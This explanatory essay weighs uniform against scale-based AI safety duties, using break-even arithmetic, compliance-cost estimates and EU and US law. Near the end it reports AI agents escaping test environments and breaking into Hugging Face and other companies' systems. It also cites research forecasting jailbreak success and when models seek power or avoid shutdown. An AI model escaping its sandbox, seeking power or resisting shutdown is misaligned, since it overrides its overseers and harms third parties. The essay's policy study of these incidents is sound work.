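# Should AI Safety Duties Grow with Deployment or Apply Equally at Any Scale?

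## What it means for safety duties to scale with use

Some AI regulations bind every provider of a given kind of system. Others begin, or grow stricter, once a system has many users or its maker earns a lot of money. Governments had to choose between these approaches in labour, banking and drug law long before they regulated AI.

Two companies offer the same chatbot, built on the same underlying model. One has 5,000 users and the other has 150 million. Both chatbots will make the same mistakes about the safe dose of a medicine. If one user in 100,000 acts on such a mistake and comes to harm each year, the small company can expect one injury every twenty years, and the large one 1,500 injuries a year. That is a good reason to ask more of the large company. But the small company's one injured user is hurt just as badly, and some dangers, such as help with building a weapon, need only one user.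 The question is which duties should apply to both companies, such as testing the chatbot before release, reporting accidents to a regulator, or paying staff to look into complaints.

A *safety duty* is a legal obligation to test, document, monitor, report on or restrict an AI system. A *uniform duty* binds every provider of a given kind of system, whatever its size or reach, while a *scaled duty* begins or becomes stricter as some measured quantity rises. *Deployment volume* is how much people use a system, measured in users, queries, decisions or copies in service. The choice of unit matters because the counts can differ widely. If forty recruiters use a hiring tool to sort a million applications, the tool has forty users and a million decisions, and the people it might wrong are the applicants.

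If safety duties scale with use, the law must set the point at which they begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024 to advise California on the most capable general-purpose models. Here, the *trigger* is the quantity that the law measures, such as monthly users, and the *threshold* is the value at which the duty begins, such as 45 million. The two terms are separate because legislators can choose a sensible trigger and a bad threshold, or the reverse.

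### Whether a duty applies, how strict it is, and who checks

People who argue about scaling safety duties often mean different things by it. A law can impose a duty only above a certain size. It can also impose the duty on everyone but make it stricter as size increases, or hold everyone to one standard and have the regulator watch big companies more closely.

American labour law has a clear example of a duty that applies only above a size threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the enterprise coverage threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and so escapes its recordkeeping duties. Under US drug law, pharmacies that prepared medicines in small batches were similarly exempt from the rules for drug factories.

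The EU's AI Act varies how strict its duties are, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes its two layers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must supply some documentation, meet transparency requirements and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

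Banking is the usual example of closer checking. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. They also face tougher capital requirements, so in practice stricter rules and closer checking tend to occur together.

If the law exempts the small company from testing, its chatbot's 5,000 users lose the protection entirely. If the law requires both companies to run the same test but the regulator reads only the large company's results, the small company still breaks the law by skipping the test, and an injured user can point to that in court. A company that never expects an inspection may behave as if it had no duty. Even so, "small providers should get a lighter regime" is too vague to accept or reject until someone specifies whether it would remove the duty to test or only the regulator's review of the results.

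### What the law can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers into four kinds.

*Properties of the developer* include headcount and revenue. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. For AI, the report advises against such triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by conventional measures such as headcount, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model. A headcount rule would also cover a giant manufacturer that is only trying out AI.

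*The cost of the model* can mean money, data, energy or, most often, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. The report draws a parallel with the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for chemical plants and certain other facilities that emit at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and for all other facilities that emit at least 250 tons. The parallel is odd because tons of pollutant are much more closely tied to harm than dollars or operations are, but it shows that one trigger can have different thresholds for different kinds of source.

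*Properties of the model* are what it can do, for instance how well it scores on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. A duty based on them resembles the US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. That limit is the same however many products are sold.

*Impact* covers how many people use a model and what they use it for. The EU's Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The report says the type of use also matters, because a model that helps decide who gets a job or a flat has more effect per query than one that writes birthday poems.

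The report recommends choosing the trigger to fit the law's aim. A legislator who wants to shelter startups can measure headcount or revenue. One who wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability would naturally measure that ability, and one worried about large-scale harm from wide adoption should measure adoption.

A trigger that fits the aim may still be unworkable, and the report gives three practical tests. The first is *determination time*, or when the quantity can be known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns test scores only once the model exists, and downstream impact only after release. This limits which duties can depend on the trigger, because a developer can't follow a rule about choosing training data if it learns only a year after training that the rule applies. The second test is *measurability*, or whether the quantity is easy to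 measure and people agree on the method. The third is *external verifiability*, or whether anyone outside the company can check the figure. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Researchers who studied the rule found that hardly any companies visibly complied.

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible triggers against a similar set of tests. They call the result a first-pass ranking, and the ratings are their own judgements. Three of the rows matter most here.

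| Trigger | Tracks risk | Ease of measurement | Known before release? | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes, even before training | High |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Yes, but not before training | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | Sometimes | Medium |

### Why user counts fit the aim and arrive late

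The number of users gets a split rating because it tracks some kinds of harm better than others. More users mean more accidents and, to some extent, more misuse, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with bad intentions. But the number is a poor measure of the risk from a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or from one stolen before release.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes harms that exist only because a model is widely used. It focuses on models that shape what people read and believe. A chatbot that leans slightly to one side of a political question will sway a few of its users a little. This hardly matters to a country if the chatbot has 5,000 users, but with tens of millions the small effects add up to a shift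 in public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues think these harms are less severe than what the most capable models might one day do, but are almost certainly happening already. The EU's AI Act allows for both concerns. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market.

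For widespread harm, user counts are the natural trigger for safety duties because they measure how many people a system reaches, while compute and revenue measure that only indirectly.

The problem with tying safety duties to user numbers is timing. A startup cannot know before launch whether it will have 5,000 users or 150 million, and a duty that depends on the count will begin after the harm has had time to spread. But a company that puts a new model into a chatbot with 150 million existing users knows the count before release, which probably explains the "sometimes" in the table. A law could therefore tie even a pre-release test to the user count for established products, but not for new ones.

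Counting users is also harder than the "high" rating for ease of measurement suggests. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and propose to count those who send it more than some minimum number of requests in a month. If users don't have to register, the provider would have to count internet addresses, and one person may have several. A software company that builds a model into its own app may look like a single customer to the model's provider, even if thousands of people use the app. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that whoever runs the app report its users as well. They don't accept public signs of popularity, such as downloads or press coverage, as a substitute, so the figures have to come from the providers, and outsiders are poorly placed to check them.

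The definition also leaves out people who are affected by a model but never type anything into it. Röttger and colleagues exclude them deliberately, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. This is reasonable for chatbots, but for the hiring tool the definition would count the forty recruiters and leave out the people who submitted the million applications.

### Who holds which position

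The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants duties to follow market success, which would benefit the AI startups it invests in. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that the cost of a model is a poor guide to the size of the company behind it, because developers increasingly build on each other's work. For example, DeepSeek made a model by further training one of Meta's open models. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it, at both companies, might come to $1 billion. Compute thresholds also go out of date as chips improve; a speaker in a16z's *What counts as an AI startup* calls any such number in a law "a time bomb". A company with large revenue, by contrast, can afford lawyers and auditors. The California report would class revenue as a property of the developer,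 but Appenzeller and Perault see it as a measure of how people use the product. It is a loose measure, since a free chatbot can reach millions of people before it earns much. The effect also depends on where the threshold is set. Appenzeller and Perault consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million too low and view a Texas proposal of $100 billion more favorably. On this view, the chatbot with 150 million users would owe the heavier duties if it earned enough, and the one with 5,000 would almost certainly owe none.

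Heim and Koessler, in a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), would use compute to screen models for capability. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk and want it only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then decide which precautions the law requires. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, divide the work in much the same way. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay Transformer published a month after the SB 1047 veto, argues that without such a filter every new model would need expensive safety tests, which would ruin many startups, and that user counts become available too late to catch a dangerous model before release. The filter depends on compute rising with capability, and that link has weakened. According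 to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Under this position, the two chatbot companies' user counts are irrelevant to the dangerous-capability test, because the developer of the shared model runs it once, before either company has any users. Heim and Koessler say, however, that most AI duties should not depend on compute at all, and that rules on copyright and privacy should cover every general-purpose model.

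The remaining position is that systems with the same hazard should carry the same duties, whoever makes them and however many people use them. The best-known statement of a view close to this is Newsom's veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warns that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models may be equally or more dangerous. Newsom also objects, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He did not ask for identical duties for everyone, and a year later he signed a law that uses compute and revenue. Some states have based duties more directly on hazard. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*,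 point to Utah, Texas and Colorado, whose 2024 act defined a high-risk system as one that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Under such a rule, the two chatbot companies owe the same duties as long as their customers use the chatbot for the same things. If the company with 5,000 users sells to landlords who screen tenants with it, and the one with 150 million mostly helps people cook dinner, the small company owes more.

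## Which duties become worth their cost as use grows

Testing a chatbot for safety costs about the same whether 5,000 people use it or 150 million, so a *fixed-cost duty* like this becomes better value as use grows. Paying someone to review the chatbot's conversations is a *per-use duty*. Its cost rises with every user, so growth doesn't change whether it is worth the cost.

### The break-even number of users

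Suppose a law requires a yearly safety test. Call its cost F and the number of users N. The test lowers each user's yearly risk of injury by d, and each injury does harm worth h in money. On average the test prevents N × d injuries a year, so it is worth its cost when

N × d × h > F.

Dividing both sides by d × h gives the break-even number of users, N*:

N* = F / (d × h).

For a per-use duty, let c be the cost per user per year. The total cost is N × c and the total benefit is N × d × h. The number of users appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

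d × h > c.

In the earlier example, one chatbot user in 100,000 came to harm each year. If the test would prevent all of these injuries, each injury does $1 million of harm, and the test costs $2 million a year, then the benefit d × h is $10 per user and the test breaks even at 200,000 users. The company with 5,000 users would spend $2 million to prevent $50,000 of harm, while the company with 150 million would spend the same amount to prevent $1.5 billion. Human review that removed the same risk for $2 per user would make sense even for the small company, which would spend $10,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm.

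Many duties have both fixed and per-use costs. A complaints desk needs software and a manager before the first complaint arrives, and then staff time for each one. The break-even number of users becomes F / (d × h − c), so a duty that costs $2 million plus $2 per user breaks even at 250,000 users. Bradford (2004), a law professor, derived the same formula for business regulation in general in *Does Size Matter?* and recommends measuring size by whatever makes the benefits grow, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or tons discharged for a pollution rule. For the hiring tool, that means counting applications.

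The result depends heavily on how much harm each injury does. If one injury did $1 billion of harm instead of $1 million, the test would break even at 200 users. This is why harms that a single use can cause need separate treatment.

### What the duties cost

Published estimates of AI compliance costs run from a few thousand dollars to over a million, mainly because they price different duties.

The lowest figures come from California, which commissioned an estimate for new privacy rules that also cover automated decisions. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the state's economists expected a risk assessment to take each business 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768. Letting customers opt out of automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of programming, or $21,874 to $32,810. Each later year would cost 15–30% as much. Rinehart thinks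 these figures are too low, since many small businesses would have to hire consultants and might pay $17,760 for the risk assessment alone. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and changing the product. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimates that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS had worked on the cost study behind the Commission's proposal, and published the article to rebut a claim that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. That claim applied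 a 17% overhead to all AI spending, but CEPS had assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would bear the cost, and the full 17% applied only to companies that did none of the required work already. The German AI Association, a trade body, gave a higher estimate of €300,000 a year in operating costs, which The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites in arguing against the Act.

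Developers of large models face the highest compliance costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, shortly before negotiators settled the final text. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the total was about €824,000: €362,500 for an internal testing team, €101,162 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, the total rose only to about €1.4 million. As a share of the investment in the model, the cost fell from 1.34% to 0.07%. Those percentages look small partly because The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of reusable chips as an investment in a single model. The cost in euros doesn't depend on that choice and is nearly fixed across the two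 models.

The table divides each estimate by the $10 (or €10) of prevented harm per user in the chatbot example.

| Duty | Estimated cost | Break-even number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, California (Rinehart) | $6,768 in the first year | about 680 |
| Opt-out from automated decisions, California (Rinehart) | $21,874–32,810 in the first year | about 2,200–3,300 |
| Quality management system, EU (CEPS) | €193,000–330,000 to set up | about 19,000–33,000 |
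| Testing and documenting a 10²⁴ FLOP model (The Future Society) | about €824,000 per model | about 82,000 |
| Testing and documenting a 10²⁶ FLOP model (The Future Society) | about €1.4 million per model | about 141,000 |

These break-even points assume that every duty removes the same risk as the test in the example, but an opt-out form surely does not. If the opt-out prevented ten cents of harm per user instead of ten dollars, it would need 220,000 to 330,000 users to break even. The cost studies don't estimate how much harm each duty prevents, and Bradford quotes the view that benefit figures for social regulation are mostly "guesstimates".

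The calculation can still show how much harm an evaluation must prevent to break even at a given threshold. Suppose a legislator requires the €1.4 million evaluation only for models with at least 45 million users, the threshold in the EU's platform law. The evaluation would break even at that threshold if it prevented about three cents of harm per user per year. Anyone who thinks it prevents more should favor a lower threshold, unless there is another reason for the high one, such as a regulator with too few staff.

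Much of this work adds no cost for the biggest developers because they already do it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares AI laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that the US state bills that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already does. A newcomer without a testing team would have to pay for all of it. But AI may make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. If that cut the cost of a test by 90%, the break-even number of users would also fall by 90%. A threshold based on the old cost would then exempt many companies for which the test had become worthwhile.

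### Why rare failures appear only at scale

The formula treats the risk as known, but a provider has to find out how often its system fails, and a small test will usually miss a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

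Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests with no failures, a provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

An AI system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 3 times in every 10,000 uses. That rate would mean 30,000 failures a day for a system used 100 million times a day, and one or two for a system used 5,000 times. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests can't show that. To be confident that the larger system fails less than once a day, its provider would need 300 million tests without a failure.

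The large system should be tested more because a further million tests cost the same at either company but protect 20,000 times as many uses at the large one. This holds even though each use of the large system is no riskier than each use of the small one. The argument for scaling duties with use therefore applies to how much testing the law requires, as well as to whether it requires any.

The same arithmetic applies to monitoring after release. A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses would turn up ten times a day in the large system and about once every five and a half years in the small one. The small company could watch its logs carefully and never see the problem. It would learn much more from the large company's incident reports, provided both systems run on the same model.

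A developer can get more out of a small test by measuring how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous request many times and then comply. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request, which is informative even if every answer so far has been a refusal. They took the ten riskiest requests in the test and converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). In theory, and often in practice, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They extended that line to estimate how risky the worst request would be in a much larger deployment.

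Jones and colleagues tested their prediction method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests designed to get instructions out of Anthropic's Claude models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers predicted how likely the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The researchers also found that a deployment could be very likely to produce at least one harmful answer even when no single request was likely to.

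A factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal standard. The test requests and the deployment requests came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt and ordinary users find new things to do with a chatbot. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 requests, while popular models handle billions a day. Still, the method is more useful to a regulator than a count of clean tests. Its cost is mostly fixed, so it suits widely used systems best.

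A tiny percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, so these rates amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. At the same rates, the chatbot with 5,000 users would have seven or eight people in the first group and three or four in the second.

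The figures cover people in distress and don't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped. OpenAI also warns that the estimates are rough, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. But the company acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was.

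OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the answers and tested the model on over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By OpenAI's own automated grading, 91% of the new model's answers met the company's standards, up from 77%. A company with 5,000 users couldn't pay for that work, but it could show a crisis hotline to anyone who mentions suicide, which costs almost nothing per user.

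### One model behind many products

Companies that build on the same model share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 companies each sell a chatbot based on one model, and each has 5,000 users. Each company is far below the break-even point of 200,000 users, so a law that counts each company's users separately would exempt them all. Together they have 5 million users, and a $2 million test of the shared model would prevent $50 million of harm a year.

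N should therefore be the number of people who depend on whatever is being tested. That includes the users of every product built on the model when the model itself is tested, but only one company's users when that company's own filters or instructions are tested. Both kinds of test matter, because a company's instructions can change how the model behaves. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and predicted how likely the worst of them was to make Claude choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

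Sharing a model also changes who gets hurt. Suppose a well-qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which uses a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten employers use the same tool, and it treats the application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared tool they all fall on the same people.

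Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes research by a team that suspected reliance on the same models and training data would leave some people with bad outcomes from every system. In a 2023 study of skin images, the team found racial disparities of this kind in the models' predictions but not in those of dermatologists. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* sets out the opposite worry, that if many equally accurate models disagree, a person's outcome depends on which model a company happens to have chosen, though that person can at least try another company.

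When failures coincide, harm can grow faster than the number of users, because a second opinion from the same model doesn't help. In the formula, h then rises with N. This makes the case for asking more of the most widely used models stronger than it is in the simple calculation.

### The case for exempting small companies

If a fixed-cost duty isn't worth its cost below some number of users, the obvious response is to exempt everyone below it. Economists call this tiering. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled an industry in which companies' managers differ in skill and the regulator taxes the harm companies cause. Collecting the tax costs both the company and the regulator money. They showed that if compliance gets cheaper per unit as companies grow, lighter rules for small ones can, under certain circumstances, make some people better off and nobody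 worse off.

Bradford argues more generally that as a company shrinks, the benefit of regulating it shrinks towards zero while the fixed cost stays the same, so there must be some size below which the rule costs more than it is worth. The law professor Richard Pierce had objected that small businesses cause more than their share of the harm. Bradford replies that this would lower the break-even size without removing it. If the small chatbot company's users faced five times as much preventable risk, for instance, the break-even point would fall from 200,000 users to 40,000, which would still exempt the company with its 5,000 users.

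A uniform duty could also weaken competition by forcing small companies to close. A $2 million test costs $400 per user at the company with 5,000 users and just over one cent per user at the company with 150 million. Even if every user of the small chatbot paid $20 a month, the test would cost more than the company's annual revenue. Bradford discusses a study of US pollution rules in which average plant size grew sharply in the industries that faced the most enforcement. The break-even formula omits the harm from losing a competitor because it counts only current users. A company with 5,000 users today might have a million in two years, or might push the large company to make a better product.

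European policymakers have taken this argument seriously. European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that several scholars worry the AI Act could hinder deployment and slow innovation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the Act's relief for small and medium-sized businesses to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies. The relief includes simpler technical documentation, and Eunews (2025) reports expected savings of at least €225 million a year. The German AI Association supports the change, arguing in its response to the proposal (KIBV, 2026) that companies just past the old limit have the same trouble with compliance and raising money. That is probably true, but companies just past the new limit could make the same argument.

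Bradford does not think saving small businesses justifies an exemption in itself. If a rule prevents more harm than the cheapest way of responding to it costs, the rule should apply, even if the cheapest response is to close. Companies can also respond by merging. In Bradford's example, a rule costs each of five companies $100 and produces a benefit of $90 at each, so it seems wasteful. If the five merge, compliance costs $350 and the merger costs $50, which together are less than the $450 benefit, so the rule is worth applying. Small AI companies might not need to merge, since they could buy tests from a specialist that spreads the cost over many clients. After also considering the cost of running an exemption and other practical matters, Bradford finds the case for exempting small businesses ambiguous.

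### What an exemption does to harm

The break-even calculation treats each company's number of users as fixed, but an exemption can change that number, because an exempt company avoids the cost of compliance and doesn't pay for the harm it causes. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) argues that small companies may cause a disproportionate share of harm because the exemption shifts harmful business to them.

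Suppose human review costs $2 per user and only companies with more than 200,000 users have to provide it. An exempt company can charge $1 less and win customers from a larger company that must provide review. Each switch saves $2 in review costs but adds $10 of expected harm, for a net loss of $8. If a per-use duty is worth its cost, exempting small companies from it harms both their existing users and the users they attract.

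A fixed-cost duty that forces a small chatbot to close can help or hurt society, depending on whether the chatbot's value exceeds its harm. Suppose the chatbot with 5,000 users causes $10 of expected harm per user each year and gives each user $8 of value after running costs. If a $2 million test forces it to close, society gains $10,000 a year. If each user gets $50 of value instead, closing it loses $200,000 a year. The first case is plausible only if the harm falls on other people or users underestimate it, since people who understood the risk would not use a chatbot that did them more harm than good. The harm falls on others when a landlord's chatbot wrongly turns away tenants, and users underestimate it when they trust a wrong dose.

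Kaplow concludes that the best exemption may be none, however expensive compliance is, and that higher compliance costs don't necessarily favour a larger exemption. Suppose a company could earn the same profit either by accepting regulation or by shrinking to just below the threshold. If it shrinks, it saves the cost of compliance but loses an equal amount of profit from the customers it gives up. Society gains nothing overall from the saving, so only the change in harm matters.

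A company that shrinks to escape a rule can raise or lower total harm. Suppose it has 300,000 users and would have to shrink to 200,000 to be exempt. If regulation cuts the harm per user from $10 to $2, shrinking raises total harm from $600,000 to $2 million. If regulation only cuts it from $10 to $8, shrinking lowers total harm from $2.4 million to $2 million, provided the 100,000 users who leave don't go to another exempt company. Economists have measured this kind of avoidance in several countries and usually treat it as a drawback of thresholds, but in Kaplow's model it is sometimes a benefit.

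Governments could exempt small companies from a test and still make them pay for the harm they cause. Kaplow considers a tax on exempt companies' output, which would discourage the least valuable products without imposing a fixed cost. Lawsuits can also make companies pay, but Kaplow notes that they work less well against small companies, which may be unable to pay damages and have less reputation to lose. The chatbot company with 5,000 users can expect one $1 million injury in twenty years. It may not have $1 million when that happens, or it may have closed before then.

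## Harms that do not wait for wide use

The break-even calculation works when harm grows roughly in proportion to use. Some AI harms don't, so a company with few or no users can be as dangerous as one with 150 million.

### One user with a dangerous model

Suppose a chatbot could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Attackers look for a model that is capable enough and will answer them, so if a large company refuses, they can try a small one. This means a small chatbot can be riskier than its user count suggests. If attackers were spread evenly, at one in every 10 million users, a chatbot with 150 million users would have about 15 of them, and one with 5,000 would almost certainly have none.

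The expected loss is therefore closer to

A × g × s × L,

where A is the number of people anywhere who would try, g is the chance that one of them gets the model to help, s is how much that help raises the chance of success, and L is the loss if the attack succeeds. The number of ordinary users has dropped out. What matters is capability, which determines s, and access, which determines g. A company that checks who its fifty customers are and what they want the model for has a lower g than one with fifty anonymous customers.

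The possible harm can be so large that even a small developer should test its model. For an attack that would do €10 billion of harm, the €1.4 million evaluation that The Future Society priced is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of the attack by 1 in 7,000. Nobody can estimate such a probability well, so developers can't rely on this calculation to decide how much to spend. Studying the model and who can access it would improve the estimate, but a count of its users would add very little.

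An exemption for small companies would make matters worse, because exempt companies would attract the customers that everyone else had turned away.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Only some of these risks grow with use, so applying the same minimum number of users to all of them would delay safety duties too long for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

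Testing the underlying model won't always be enough. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once someone connects it to tools and gives it a lasting memory. A small company can therefore create a dangerous ability that the model's developer never tested, and the company would have to test what it added, however few customers it has.

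### Damage before release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). More disclosures followed. Cai and Satter, also of Reuters, described a separate case in which an outside testing company's mistake let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. The models were under test, so it made no difference how many customers either company had.

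A law that applies only after release will also fail to cover *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. A company may also use models it never releases to help build their successors, a use Pistillo considers potentially concerning.

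The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests were partly about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's public position is that it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

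The companies may have a good defence, because the Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to testing. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reports an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

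Pistillo separates testing from internal use. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, and the Commission's guidelines give use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover a company that uses an unreleased model in its legal department. It might not cover a model used only for research, and it probably wouldn't cover tests done before any internal use.

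The text therefore seems to favour Scannell on pure testing. But the Commission has another argument if the company means to sell the model that escaped. Under the EU's code of practice, the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers development before a model reaches the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

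Even if the official's reading wins, the Act would apply only after a model had escaped and done some damage. The threat of a fine would give companies a reason to build secure test environments, but they would not have to show a regulator that an environment was secure before using it. Legislators can avoid this problem by explicitly covering internal use. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But this duty still depends on the developer's size, and a smaller company's agents could do the same damage if they were just as capable.

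### Models whose users nobody can count

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it. The developer then cannot reliably count the model's users. One person may download the model and never open it, and another may build it into an app with a million users. Companies that host the model for others can count their own customers, but those counts give only a minimum. Röttger and colleagues' measure of reach would exclude anyone who runs a model on a laptop, because that person sends no requests to any provider.

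The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) examines tools that turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes. Many of these tools run on open image models, which a user can adapt to depict a particular person with only a handful of photographs. It cites researchers who found nearly 35,000 such adapted models available for public download. On the forum 4chan, users share step-by-step guides, download the software and make the images on their own computers, where neither platforms nor payment companies can see this use.

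Oversight after release therefore works poorly. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while people are using them, and found that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. But the ratings are based on large commercial providers and hold only if the company running the model cooperates. Someone with the parameters can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

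The developer of an open-weight model has most of its influence before release. It can test the model, including a version with the safeguards deliberately removed, and it can decide not to publish. After release, it can't recall the copies or review anyone's conversations. A duty that began at 45 million users would probably never take effect, and if it did, the developer could do little by then. Developers should therefore be required to test capable open-weight models before release, however popular they expect them to be. Requiring the same of every hobbyist who adapts an image model would be pointless, and a law against making harmful images would suit them better.

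### Small services built to do harm

The chatbot in the earlier example harms one user in 100,000 by mistake, whereas a "nudify" site that works as intended harms someone nearly every time it processes a photograph of a person who hasn't consented.

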